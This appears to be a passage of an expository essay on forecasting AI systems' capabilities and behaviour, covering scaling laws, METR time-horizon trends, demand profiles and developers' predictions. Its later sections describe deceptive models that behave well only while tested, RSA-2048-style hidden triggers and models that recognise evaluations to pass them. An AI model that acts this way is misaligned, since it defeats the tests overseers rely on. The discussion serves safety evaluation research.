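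Prediction also depends on how much anyone knows about the change. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, no record of its past behaviour can rule out any action. The agent might expect every patient's blood pressure to switch to the other value, and expect that treatment 0 would then cure everyone and treatment 1 would cure nobody. Nothing it has seen contradicts this, because no patient has been seen at both values. The table gives the smallest possible preference gaps in the medical example under this and other assumptions.

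| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Something about blood pressure will change | −1 | −1 |
| 90% of new patients will have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.56 or higher | −1 or higher |
| All new patients will have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but the agent's beliefs about the old patients may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
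| As above with correct beliefs, but the agent has its own idea of recovery | −0.64 or higher | −0.82 or higher |

The second row is for patients in the new group whose blood pressure is 1. The method behind it isn't exact, so an agent may be predictable even when the method fails to show it.

The fourth row relaxes grounding by letting the agent's probability for any event be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these two figures by trying random sets of beliefs, which can miss the worst set. A direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9.

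In the last row, the observer can't see exactly what the agent cares about. She knows only that when a patient recovers by her measure, the agent agrees at least 90% of the time. The preference gap for a treatment is then at least

0.9 × (share of patients who had the condition and recovered on that treatment) − 1

This is never above zero, so she can't rule out an action from this assumption alone, however good her data are. She would also need to know how the agent regards patients who don't recover.

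An agent may also ignore small differences. If it reliably avoids an action only when an alternative is better by some margin, the smallest possible gap has to exceed that margin, not just zero.

Causal knowledge can narrow the range much more. Suppose the observer knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, and that the agent believes this too. Patients whose blood pressure the drug sets to 1 should then respond like those who already had that blood pressure. The agent will expect success rates of 1 and 0.5 and prescribe treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues work through a weaker version of this assumption, which applies only among patients who share some other recorded trait, and it also gives tighter bounds. A forecaster who reweights one office's results to predict another's makes a similar assumption about the offices, but here the agent must also hold the assumption.

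Each added assumption excludes some of the models the agent might have. The prediction becomes more precise but applies to fewer agents, much as a narrower range of R covered fewer possible moth populations. The first theorem applies to any agent that meets its two assumptions, whatever the agent is made of, but in the medical example it can't rule out either of the two treatments.

### What the agent believes about harm and fairness

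An observer might also want to know whether an agent thinks its choice will hurt somebody. Bellot and colleagues count a patient as harmed if she would have been better off under some default action. Suppose the default is treatment 0, and the agent knows that treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 60%. Nobody can give the same patient each treatment separately and compare the results. The agent might therefore believe that treatment 1 cures everyone whom treatment 0 would have cured, and so harms nobody. Or it might believe that the 40% whom treatment 1 fails to cure are exactly the people whom treatment 0 would have cured. In this example, the agent's past behaviour shows only that its estimate of harm lies between 0% and 40% of patients, even in the environment where people observed it.

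Behaviour shows even less about the agent's view of fairness. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if the agent believes it would have led to the same utility had that person belonged to another group. Suppose the average utility for women is 0.7. The agent could believe that the same women would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 as men, so the believed difference (as men minus as women) lies between −0.7 and 0.3. This range is always 1 wide and includes zero, so the observer can never conclude from behaviour that the agent means to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

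The researchers also consider direct discrimination, meaning the difference it would make to change a person's group and hold everything else fixed. The range for this depends more on the data, but their formulas imply that it always includes zero too. These results are about what the agent believes. An observer can still see that a system turns down more women than men with the same qualifications, and may not need to know what it believes to object.

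### Whether language models meet the assumptions

There is some reason to think that capable AI systems act on causal models. Bellot and colleagues cite proofs that an agent must have learned such a model if it adapts to a large enough set of changes, or performs well enough at a varied enough set of simple tasks. There is also experimental evidence from Li and colleagues, who found in 2022 that a network trained on descriptions of moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board, which it used to predict legal moves in positions it hadn't seen. But Vafa and colleagues' taxi network shows that an AI system can do well at a task without a consistent model of what the task is about.

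Grounding is a strong assumption for an office agent. Its developers didn't train it in the accounts office where the manager observes it, so it may not know that it gets 11% of handwritten invoices wrong. The proof also requires data on what happens after every action, including those the agent rarely takes. If an agent always checks with a clerk before it changes bank details, its record has no data on what happens when it changes them without checking.

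Language models don't clearly choose what they believe is best, either. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answers kept changing, which wouldn't happen with an agent that had a single best answer.

Bellot and colleagues list further limitations. Their models have no feedback loops, whereas an office agent's emails affect what clerks send it next. Their bounds assume unlimited data and make no use of what an AI system says about itself. A manager could ask the agent what it would do, though she might not be able to trust the answer.

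Most of these problems make prediction harder, because dropping an assumption allows more possible agents. The proof that a record may not determine what an agent will do is therefore more secure than the proof that a record can sometimes rule out an action. Agents that follow fixed rules are an exception. If developers managed to train an agent never to change bank details without asking, the manager could rule that action out without knowing anything about the agent's expected utilities.

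The bounds can also make an agent look less predictable than it is, because they treat every model that fits the record alike, however implausible. If the observer has some reason to think that model A is ten times as likely as model B, and that no other model is worth considering, she can forecast treatment 1 with about 91% confidence, even though she can't rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't include such probabilities. The limit also applies only to an observer who relies on behaviour alone. One who could read the agent's beliefs directly from its network might be able to tell A from B.

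### Actions that nobody listed

The theorem assumes that the observer has a full list of the agent's possible actions. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators have argued that for some systems nobody can write down all the possibilities in advance. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) explains their distinction. A system is unpredictable if we can list everything it might do but can't tell which will happen, and unprestatable if we can't complete the list. Their main example is evolution, in which organisms find new uses for what they already have. Feathers existed before any animal flew with them. Kauffman calls the steps open to a system at a given time the adjacent possible, and *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) describes how each step a system takes opens up further ones.

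Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, say that the living world and human art are unprestatable, but that current AI systems are, at least to some extent, "unpredictable but not unprestatable".

They are literally right if we look only at what a language model writes. A model that writes with 100,000 different word pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 1,000 pieces each, a finite number. Palessandro argues that the possible descriptions of a finite system can in principle be listed, though doing so may be hopeless in practice. For an infinite system, listing them can be impossible even in principle. Palessandro constructs one in which we know every variable that could ever matter, but no algorithm can determine, for each variable, whether it ever will.

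But the manager of the shipping company needs a list of actions, such as "pays the thief" or "asks a clerk", rather than a list of texts. Which action a text performs depends on the office. The same one-line email might be a polite reply at one firm and an authorisation to pay at another. If people keep finding new ways to organise their work, it may be impossible to list everything an agent's replies can bring about, even if the replies themselves can be listed.

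An incomplete list of the agent's possible actions does less harm to weak predictability than to strong predictability. Suppose that asking a clerk ranks above paying at once in every model that fits the agent's record. The manager can then rule out paying at once, no matter how many other actions the agent has. But if she has ruled out everything on her list except asking a clerk, she still can't conclude that the agent will ask one, because it might do something she hadn't listed, such as ringing the supplier on the number printed on an old invoice.

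## Predicting what AI systems will be able to do

Training a large language model is very expensive, so developers want to know how good it will be before they start. They usually train small networks, measure how performance improves with size, and extrapolate using formulas known as scaling laws. These formulas give very precise predictions, but only of one quantity.

### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training text and computing power. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

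L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of word pieces in the training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next piece. To calculate it, we take the probability the network gave to each piece that actually came next, take minus the natural logarithm, and average over the text. A network that always gave the right piece a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, since nobody can always guess a writer's next word. The other two terms are the loss added by the network's limited size and by the limited amount of text.

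Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, this gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The formula gives 1.99 for a network four times as large trained on 300 billion pieces of text, which takes about as much computing power. So the smaller network should be better. The researchers had estimated the formula's constants from more than 400 networks, nearly all much smaller than these two. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter network, called Chinchilla, and it did beat DeepMind's older 280-billion-parameter one.

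The formula is precise and covers networks of many sizes, but it predicts only the average error, and only on text like the training text. Similarly, Fisher's principle about sex ratios covers a huge number of species but only one of their traits.

An average can also hide the changes people care about. Suppose that one word piece in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a better network gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 10%. It has gone from nearly always failing at arithmetic to nearly always succeeding, but its loss has fallen by only

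0.001 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 0.002

A forecaster who knew the loss to two decimal places couldn't tell whether the network had learned to add.

### From average error to particular tasks

Researchers have tried to bridge this gap with a second curve, which predicts the score on a task from the loss. In the best case, the score y is

y = a × exp(cx) + b

where x measures the average error and a, b and c are constants for that task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse as networks improved, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed low and then shot up. Many of these tasks were well-known tests, not oddities that someone had chosen to make the curves fail.

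The sudden jumps partly depend on how people score the task. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the network must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves 0.1% of the problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like almost no progress and then a leap when people score only whole answers. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn from small networks, reports that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity.

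The curves also depend on which text researchers use to measure the average error. Lourie and colleagues compared networks trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. They tested the networks on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. The two groups of networks followed the same curve when they measured the error on C4, but training on C4 looked much better when they measured it on computer code. On another test, which asks questions about a passage, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

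Two research groups could get different trends even when they used the same task and measured error on the same text. Of the ten tasks that both groups had used, three gave them different results. On a test of common sense, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's improved steadily, perhaps because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. On another set of questions, one group saw no trend, but only because its networks were too similar in average error to reveal one.

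That last case suggests that 39% understates how often a regularity exists, since some failures come from the way people looked for it. Lourie and colleagues say that their figure describes current practice, which could improve. Later work found that the curves do better when the training text stays the same. As *Small-Scale Experiments* describes, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss then corresponds to capability, even when the size and design of the network change.

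This helps a developer who keeps the same training text and makes the network bigger. It's much less useful to someone forecasting another company's next model, because she probably doesn't know what text the company will use. It also doesn't cover the later stages of training, where developers train the network on tasks with checkable results.

### Trends in what AI systems can do

Another way to forecast capability is to plot systems' results against their release dates, ignoring how the systems were made. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, does this with a measure called the time horizon. METR first measures how long people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on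 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon of leading models was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year.

The speed of this trend is more certain than any point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. This makes sense, because multiplying every point by the same number doesn't change how fast they double. Horizons of one, two and four hours would become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, each still twice the last. In Levins's terms, the doubling time is a fairly robust result. (One error could still affect it. If METR found more skilled people for the harder tasks, their times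 would make those tasks look too short.)

A steady doubling of the time horizon doesn't have to mean steady progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI systems, but beyond 30 minutes, tasks got steadily harder as they got longer. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from progress on the shorter tasks could overestimate progress on the longer ones.

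The trend may also not cover other kinds of work. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title includes a warning that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

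One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, and they can't easily do this for a choice such as which research project to start. Tom predicted only that an agent would fail more often at long tasks, so he would also need to account for how easily anyone can check the result. An agent may be able to solve a programming problem that takes people a month if it has a good set of tests, but not a shorter task that depends on taste.

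### When the conditions behind a trend change

People who extend a trend assume that whatever produced it will continue in the same way. In 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

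Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many test scores. A forecaster who extended the old trend for a year would have predicted only about half of the improvement that occurred. Like Ines, she couldn't have corrected this error by collecting more data from the earlier period.

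The size of the change is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The public can't fully check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But every estimate was above 1, so the increase itself is more certain than its size.

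METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that help from AI explains about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, AI systems have begun to change the trend that produced them. Yudkowsky's argument about self-improving AI gave a reason to expect this sort of feedback, which extrapolating from past scores did not. But his argument gave no date or rate, and METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

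A single capability can also change much faster than an average. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a model completed one of these simulations for the first time. That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI then built harder ones, including Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

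OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the cyber test Zero Energy. Two later OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, GPT-6 Astra in 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the test took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours and cost $168.

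If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in all ten of its attempts, we could be 95% confident that its success rate was below 26%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts imply, with the same confidence, a success rate of at least 78%. Both statements are fairly precise, but each covers only one model on one network, and the first would not have helped us predict the second.

Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a less abrupt change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on one set of hacking challenges, the newer model's success rate was 63% on the easy ones, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. So the Zero Energy results probably make the improvement in the underlying skills look more sudden than it was. A break-in takes many steps, and moderate gains on each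 step can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success, as in the ten-step problems. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so even the testers' ranking of difficulty was a poor guide to its results.

The Zero Energy result is strong evidence about what the models can do, because they found a way in without being shown one. It doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into every well-run company. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

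### How far findings about machine learning carry over

In his 2022 essay *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued that, despite cases like these, many experimental findings about AI systems still hold as the systems grow and gain new abilities, provided that researchers think carefully about which generalisation to draw and what might stop it from holding. He agreed that these new abilities make current trends an unreliable guide.

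One of the cases Steinhardt used was adversarial examples, which researchers described in 2013. They found that a network could mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. The networks of that time were tiny by later standards, but the weakness was still there years later, after networks had improved. The case has held up well since Steinhardt wrote. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that, when added to a request, got chatbots to answer questions their developers had trained them to refuse. Chatbots are very different from image classifiers, and the strings were visible, so the two results share only the loose finding that people can search for odd inputs that make a network fail.

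The evidence on capabilities fits this pattern. Larger networks trained on more text still have a lower average error, and AI systems have continued to improve on tasks that a computer can check. But the rate of improvement at Anthropic roughly doubled, and most of the single-task curves in Lourie and colleagues' sample were unreliable. Steinhardt was right about the general form of some findings, but his examples give a forecaster little reason to trust the numbers. The examples were also findings that had already survived, so they can't show what share of findings survive.

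### Describing tasks by what they demand

A forecaster could do better if she had a way to compare a new task with the old ones. Reweighting couldn't help the shipping company's manager with customs disputes, because the first office had none. But disputes might require abilities, such as legal knowledge and careful reasoning, that the agent's past work also required.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated tasks on 18 demands, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning or recognising what one doesn't know. Five are kinds of knowledge, such as natural science or everyday facts. The last two are how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorised a common question, and how long it would take a competent person, since ten easy sums are harder to get entirely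 right than one. They also recorded the chance of getting each question wrong by guessing, which is 75% when there are four possible answers.

A language model, GPT-4o, rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, using written guidelines with examples for each level. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This puzzle might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with numbers. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs closely, with an average agreement of 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

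A question's ratings make up its demand profile. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models to find each one's ability profile. To measure one ability, they used only questions where no other demand was higher than the demand for that ability, and plotted how often the model succeeded at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. The largest Llama model they tested had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

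An ability in this sense should depend less on the choice of questions than an average score does. The Llama model got 62% of its 3,786 science questions right. If someone repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times each, its average would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3.

The paper illustrates the method with an invented model that has only four abilities, and one task.

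| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

We should expect the model to fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Someone comparing averages would have predicted success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25. A developer can also use the profile to see what to change. Improving the third ability wouldn't help, but raising the second to 5, or finding a version of the task that demands only level 1 of it, should make success likely.

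For real models, the researchers trained a random forest to predict the probability that a given model would answer a question correctly, based on the 18 ratings and the guessing figure. They compared it with two more flexible predictors that worked from the wording of the question. One was another random forest, which used a standard method of turning words into numbers, and the other was a small language model, which they trained further for this task.

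They tested all three predictors on held-back questions from tasks used in training, then on tasks left out of the training, and then on whole benchmarks left out. (A benchmark is a published set of test questions, often covering several tasks.) The table gives discrimination, the same measure as the c-statistic in medicine, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error, in brackets, is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. All figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the better ones.

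| Test questions from | Rated demands | Random forest using words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the trained language model distinguished successes from failures as well as the rated demands did, so a forecaster who tested only on those tasks would have had little reason to prefer the ratings besides their better calibration. On new benchmarks, the ratings did clearly better. The random forest that used words did slightly worse than chance, and its discrimination for GPT-4o was only 0.40. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the flexible predictors had learned features associated with success in the old benchmarks but not in the new ones.

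In the lottery study, random forests carried over badly to new groups of people. Two of the predictors here were also random forests, but one carried over much better than the other. Both used the same algorithm, so the advantage must have come from how the researchers described the questions. A good description seems able to provide some of the generality that an economic theory provided for lotteries.

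A discrimination of 0.75 is useful but modest. It might be good enough to choose which of two models should handle routine questions, but not to decide whether to let an agent send a large payment unchecked.

The method also worked less well for the strongest models. For GPT-4o, discrimination fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers think this is partly because they had too few very hard questions, and they propose extending the scales beyond 5. That has become more urgent because current models are far ahead of o1. The questions were also all in text, and fairly few tested how a model interacts with its surroundings. Only about 300 did much to test understanding of other people's minds, which an agent might need to notice that a message from the finance director is forged.

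Zhou and colleagues also say that comparing the profiles explains what causes a model to succeed or fail. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the ratings help prediction, because several demands tend to rise together. Questions that need abstract thinking usually need logic too, with a correlation above 0.8, and the researchers found that six of the ratings predicted nearly as well as the full set. If a model fails on questions that are high in both logic and abstraction, researchers may not be able to tell from the data which ability it lacks, just as Omar couldn't separate handwriting from odd payment terms. To find out, they would have to write questions that are high in one and low in the other.

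The ratings are useful for checking benchmarks, though. A set of civil service exam questions that was supposed to measure logical reasoning also demanded plenty of other abilities. A low score on it might therefore come from a lack of knowledge. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes how it bears on the dispute over whether language models can reason. Both sides were partly right, because some tests of reasoning need only simple problem-solving and others need advanced logic and specialised knowledge. (The figures above come from the 2025 preprint.)

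### Preferring a system whose failures people can foresee

If some systems fail in more regular ways than others, a buyer can consider this when choosing one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this case with six imaginary self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One does worse as roads get more winding, and another as fog gets thicker. For two of the others, success depends on bends and fog in a complicated way, if it follows any pattern at all. Passengers of the first system can look at a map and take a train if the road is too winding, but passengers of the two without a clear pattern can't tell beforehand which trips are likely to go wrong.

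Passengers in a self-driving car need to know whether it will get them to their destination safely, not when it will brake or change lanes. According to the paper, people can't expect a general-purpose system to succeed in every case, so they should aim to know where it will succeed and use it only there.

The paper also says that predictability should have priority over performance. This must have limits, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. But a system that fails more often can be the better choice if people can act on the forecast. Suppose half of the shipping company's invoices are handwritten, and it can choose between two agents. One gets 16% of the handwritten invoices wrong and none of the typed ones, so it fails on 8% overall. The other fails on 4% of invoices, with no pattern. Suppose also that the company's clerks can check half of the invoices and catch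 every mistake in them. With the first agent, they check the handwritten half and no errors remain. With the second, errors remain in 2% of all invoices, whichever half they check.

The first agent is better only if its failures follow the same pattern at the new firm. If they were actually caused by unusual payment terms, and those are just as common on typed invoices there, the agent might still get 8% of invoices wrong, but the clerks would catch only half the mistakes. That would leave errors in 4% of invoices, twice as many as with the agent whose failures had no pattern.

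## Predicting how AI systems will behave in situations nobody has tested

A demand profile might show that the shipping company's agent can spot a forged message from the finance director, but it wouldn't show whether the agent will then stop and ask a clerk. That is a question about conduct, which is harder to test than capability. An agent that can't add will get sums wrong in any test, but an agent that would misbehave in the office might behave perfectly in a test.

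### Why good predictions might not carry over

Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* relies on the difference between a model that hides an ability and one that pretends to be well behaved. If developers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can train it on the task. A model that fails on purpose scores badly, so the training algorithm adjusts its parameters until it does well. A model that pretends to be well behaved already gives the answers that training rewards, so training doesn't push it to change. Hubinger thought that catching such a model could be harder than training one that doesn't deceive, because a capable model would be working against the testers.

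He therefore wanted developers to be held to a higher standard of understanding as their models became more capable. One way to measure understanding would be to ask developers to predict what a model will do in new situations. Hubinger saw the appeal, because what people most want to predict about a powerful model is whether it will turn against them when it gets the chance. But he saw no clear reason why skill at predictions people can check would carry over to that one.

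Nobody can check that one directly, because of what he called "RSA-2048-style problems". RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge, and nobody has found its two prime factors. A model could in principle behave well until somebody shows it those factors, and misbehave from then on. Testers don't have the factors, so they can't run the test that would expose it. (The example is artificial, but other signals are hard to fake for more ordinary reasons. Testers would struggle to invent ten years of a real company's email.)

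Hubinger also thought that people could predict a model well without understanding it. They could guess what a language model will write by becoming experts on the kind of text found online, or by training a similar model and seeing what it does. In the same way, Ines could run a twin of the accounts agent on the first firm's invoices and correctly forecast a failure rate of 2%, without learning that handwriting had anything to do with the failures. Developers could try things with a twin that they wouldn't risk with the original, but they would still have to put the twin in a realistic version of the situation they are worried about.

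In comments under his post, Hubinger added that a test of understanding should concern the worst case rather than the average. A developer who correctly predicts 99.9% of an agent's actions may have missed the only one that matters. He also suggested a weaker standard, under which developers would have to explain each failure after it happened. That could be enough as long as people can recover from the failures.

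His argument is about models capable enough to fool their testers, and he doesn't seem to think most models are like that yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he wrote as evhub (2025), he said that most current language models were pretty well aligned, meaning that their goals mostly match what their developers intended, but that he was still very worried about future ones.

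### Whether precise predictions require understanding

In June 2023, another researcher defended prediction as a test, proposing that developers be allowed to train larger models only after predicting the outputs of the previous ones. They couldn't use another AI system to help unless they had already passed the same test on that system, which would rule out the twin. They would also have to predict the probability that the model gives to each possible next piece of text. The researcher thought that knowledge of internet text would help, but that developers would have to understand how the network works internally to bring their errors below a certain level across many prompts.

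Forecasters who pursue precision in the hope of generality are betting that enough of the first will bring the second. Suppose that two networks both output "ask a clerk" about 90% of the time. A forecaster who works to the nearest percentage point can't tell them apart. If the exact figures are 90.12% and 90.47%, a forecaster who can predict two more digits can, and she may be able to predict those digits only by knowing how each network produces its answer. But if the networks give identical probabilities on every prompt anyone tries, and differ only in some situation nobody has tried, no number of digits will help her tell them apart.

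Hubinger answered with a case like that, an imagined AI system that is very capable, has a goal of its own, and predicts internet text well because doing so serves that goal for now. A forecaster who treats it as a nearly perfect predictor of text will be right for as long as it keeps predicting well. But when it gets a good opportunity to act against people, it will do something she had no reason to expect.

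The other researcher replied that a network's exact probabilities probably reveal something about its internal workings, but was unsure how much. The researcher accepted that several different algorithms might match 200 sets of probabilities within the permitted error. The researcher also withdrew the claim that passing such a test would be enough to call a model safe, but still defended the test as one of several to use.

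Another suggestion from the same exchange seems more promising. Developers could try to predict what a model will do after someone alters its network, for instance by switching off one component or pasting in its activity from a different prompt. Knowing a lot about internet text would help little with these predictions. Testing them would also give developers more evidence than the observer had in Bellot and colleagues' proof, who saw only behaviour and so couldn't choose between two sets of beliefs that fit the record. But a developer who can predict the effect of switching off a component in familiar situations may not know what that component does in an unfamiliar one.

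### Scoring developers' predictions

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Chan turned the idea into a procedure. Chan imagined a regulator that has to approve risky models before their release. The developer gives the regulator a model and its test results. The regulator prepares more tests and describes them to the developer. The developer then has to predict, in a monitored room and without running the model, whether it will pass each test. The regulator runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

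Beating chance is easy on some sets of tests. If the model passes 90% of them, anyone who predicts a pass every time will score 90%. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power went into it. If the control group gets 90 out of 100 right and the developer gets 91, the developer hasn't shown any special insight.

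The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer who underestimates what a model can do may release a dangerous one. A regulator might therefore penalise underestimates more heavily, but developers would then have a reason to exaggerate their models' capabilities. Chan proposes that the regulator could also judge the reasoning behind each prediction, or look for developers who repeatedly overestimate.

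Chan isn't sure that any of this is worth doing. A developer who doubts its test results could run more tests instead of making predictions. Everybody may also be bad at predicting, in which case a regulator would learn little from scoring developers individually. The case for scoring predictions is that, however many tests a developer runs, real use will include situations they didn't cover, and the developer's record of past predictions shows how far to trust its predictions about those situations. But the score is most informative about situations like the ones in the regulator's tests, so Hubinger's objection fully applies to it.

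Interpreting even a simple pass on a test takes some theory. Sceptics illustrate this with two deliberately unrealistic systems. One is a table containing only a test's questions and their correct answers. It gets full marks but can't do anything outside the test. The other identifies inputs that come from a test and passes them to a well-behaved component, so its test results are the same as a safe system's, but it does something quite different with every other input.

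We know that today's language models aren't tables of answers partly because we have some idea of how they work, and not from test scores alone. People with different ideas about how a model works will interpret the same score differently. Someone who thinks a model isn't deceptive will take a clean record as good evidence of safety, while someone who suspects it is deceptive will say that a deceptive model would have produced the same record. More tests of the same kind won't settle their disagreement, so they would have to state their assumptions and look for evidence about those.

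### When a model can tell that it is facing a test

AI models have become better at recognising when somebody is testing them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing tests and choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside the network that accompanied noticing a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%.

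Neither figure measures how often the model misbehaves in real use. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, and the tests were still made-up situations. But the comparison shows that the 0% depended on the model's awareness of being tested, which would be missing in an ordinary office.

Tests can be much weaker evidence about an agent that recognises them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent is bad, meaning that it pays the thief in 5% of cases like the forged message, and an 80% chance that it never does. The agent passes 100 tests. If a bad agent treats tests like real messages, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all (0.95¹⁰⁰), so the probability that this agent is bad falls from 20% to about 0.15%. If a bad agent instead has a 95% chance of recognising each test, and behaves well whenever it does, its chance of passing all 100 rises to 78%,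 and the probability that this agent is bad falls only to 16%. If a bad agent recognised every test, it would always pass, and the probability would stay at 20%.

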